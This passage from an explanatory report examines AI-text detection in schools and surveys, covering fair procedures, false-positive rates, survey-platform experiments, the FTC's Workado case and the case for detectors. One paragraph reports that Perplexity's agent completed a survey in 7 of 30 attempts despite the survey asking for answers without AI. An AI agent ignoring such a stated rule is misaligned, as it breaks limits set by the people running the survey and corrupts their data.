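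2. Show the student the same record that the teacher sees.
3. Let a flag open a conversation, but not settle a case.
4. Measure false-positive rates in different groups before using the system.

They suggest that the teacher and student go through the timeline together, so that the student can explain a large paste on the spot. Turnitin's AI detector made this harder at WSU because only instructors saw the results, which is one of the reasons Davis gives for cancelling it. Someone also has to consider the student's reply. As Steptoe notes, the court in the Adelphi case objected that the university had failed to consider the student's evidence.

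The conversation needs limits too. Cal State Fullerton's *Addressing Misuse of Generative AI*, a guide for teaching staff, says that a student's inability to explain key concepts or vocabulary could be enough by itself to prove misconduct. That is too harsh, because nervous or weak students may struggle to explain work they did themselves.

A school may need more essays than it expects to measure a detector's error rate for different groups of students. If the detector flags none of 300 supervised essays by different students, its true false-positive rate for such essays is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 essays with no false flags. The school needs the same number from each group it wants to check, such as second-language writers, so a small college may have to pool its essays with those of other colleges.

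### What survey researchers tried

Researchers who run online surveys also need to know whether a person wrote the answers, and some have tested their rules in experiments. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in the United States in summer 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. The researchers suspected AI use if a participant admitted it, pasted something for every open question, or copied at least ten words from the survey and also pasted in at least ten from elsewhere.

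Suspected AI use depended most on the recruitment platform. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific, a site popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When they asked another group on Prolific to agree not to use AI, suspected use fell from 4 of 50 people to none, a difference that could easily be chance. Doubling the length of the survey didn't increase suspected use.

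Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, but they inferred this from other signs, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 83.7%. In addition, 29.4% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% left no keystroke data, probably because they had interfered with the tracking. A rule can therefore reduce AI use without getting people to make an honest effort.

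The two groups also answered some simple questions differently. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, compared with 1 of the other 153 participants. Xu and Malkin couldn't calculate a false-positive rate for any of these signs because nobody knew for certain who had used AI.

In February 2026, they also tested AI agents that can fill in a web form on their own. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Anthropic's Claude refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 7 of 30. In surveys without that request, both usually reported that an AI had answered. A plainly worded rule may therefore affect some agents even if it has little effect on people, although newer agents may behave differently.

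Xu and Malkin recommend asking participants not to use AI, asking afterwards whether they did, and recording large pastes without blocking them. A school could do all of this, but the consequences would be different. Xu and Malkin paid all participants, even those they suspected of using AI, so participants had no financial reason to hide it, and wrongly discarding a response would have done its writer little harm. A student can lose much more, so evidence that is good enough for cleaning up a survey may be far too weak for a disciplinary finding. In England, students lost a whole GCSE or A level in 1,125 malpractice cases of all kinds in 2025, according to Bauckham.

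### Accuracy claims and the Workado case

A company's advertised accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a detector. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of misleading customers by advertising its detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado had said it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the company had trained or adapted the model to work well only on academic writing.

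The FTC approved a final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about a detector's effectiveness unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

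The order binds only Workado and sets no minimum accuracy for detectors, so a buyer still has to ask for the evidence. An accuracy figure isn't enough, because a detector that is 98% accurate on equal numbers of human and model-written texts could flag 4% of the human ones as model-written, or 680 of the 17,000 honest essays in the example. A buyer should ask for the false-positive rate on texts of the same kind and length as its own, and which version of the software was tested to get that rate.

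### Why the rule shouldn't rely on typos or polish

Some official guidance still treats clean writing as suspicious. Cal State Fullerton's advice on spotting AI text includes looking for perfect grammar and a "lack of typos/human error". The university also says that a detector's report alone can't support a referral. A teacher who follows both might count clean spelling as the extra evidence needed for a referral, although clean spelling and a detector's flag often have the same cause.

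A rule based on clean spelling would also put far too many honest students under investigation. At the invented rates used earlier (no typos in 60% of human essays and 95% of model essays), 10,200 honest essays and 2,850 model-written ones from this term would have no typos. If the university investigated them all, 78% of the students investigated would be innocent.

Treating typos as proof of honesty would at first clear only the 150 model-written essays that contained one, but the rule would fail once students heard about it, because they could add typos. It would also reward misspelling, which makes little sense in a school that teaches spelling.

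JCQ advises teachers to compare suspicious work with the student's earlier work, including its spelling and grammar. If these have suddenly improved, a teacher can fairly ask how the student checked the essay. The rule can allow that question while stating that typos don't prove a student wrote an essay and that a lack of errors doesn't support a detector's finding that AI wrote it.

### The case for detectors

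Some of WSU's teaching staff objected to the cancellation, saying that the detector helped them choose which essays to compare with a student's earlier writing (WSU Faculty Senate, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support*). They considered it particularly useful in online and writing-heavy courses, some of which can't easily switch to in-person assessment. They weren't asking to treat a score as proof of misconduct, which WSU already prohibited.

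If a school bans detectors, teachers will still suspect students, but they will rely on their own judgement. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) encourages this with a suggested message to teachers: "You know your students. If something doesn't sound like them, question it." Readers are often much less accurate than a good detector. If teachers misjudged 36% of human texts, as the lecturers mentioned earlier did, they would suspect 6,120 of the 17,000 honest writers. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 17, and Pangram had a lower rate on human abstracts.

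A school can test a detector on a thousand supervised essays to find out whether it wrongly flags second-language writers more often than others. Testing every teacher's judgment in the same way would be much harder. Honest students also benefit from detection, because their grades lose value if other students get the same marks for a model's work.

This argument applies only to the best detectors used on fairly long texts, so it doesn't cover a free website's result for one paragraph. It supports using a detector to choose whom to talk to, but not to decide who is guilty. A school that allows this use should run every essay in the course through the detector, because if teachers check only the students they already doubt, their biases will determine who can be flagged.
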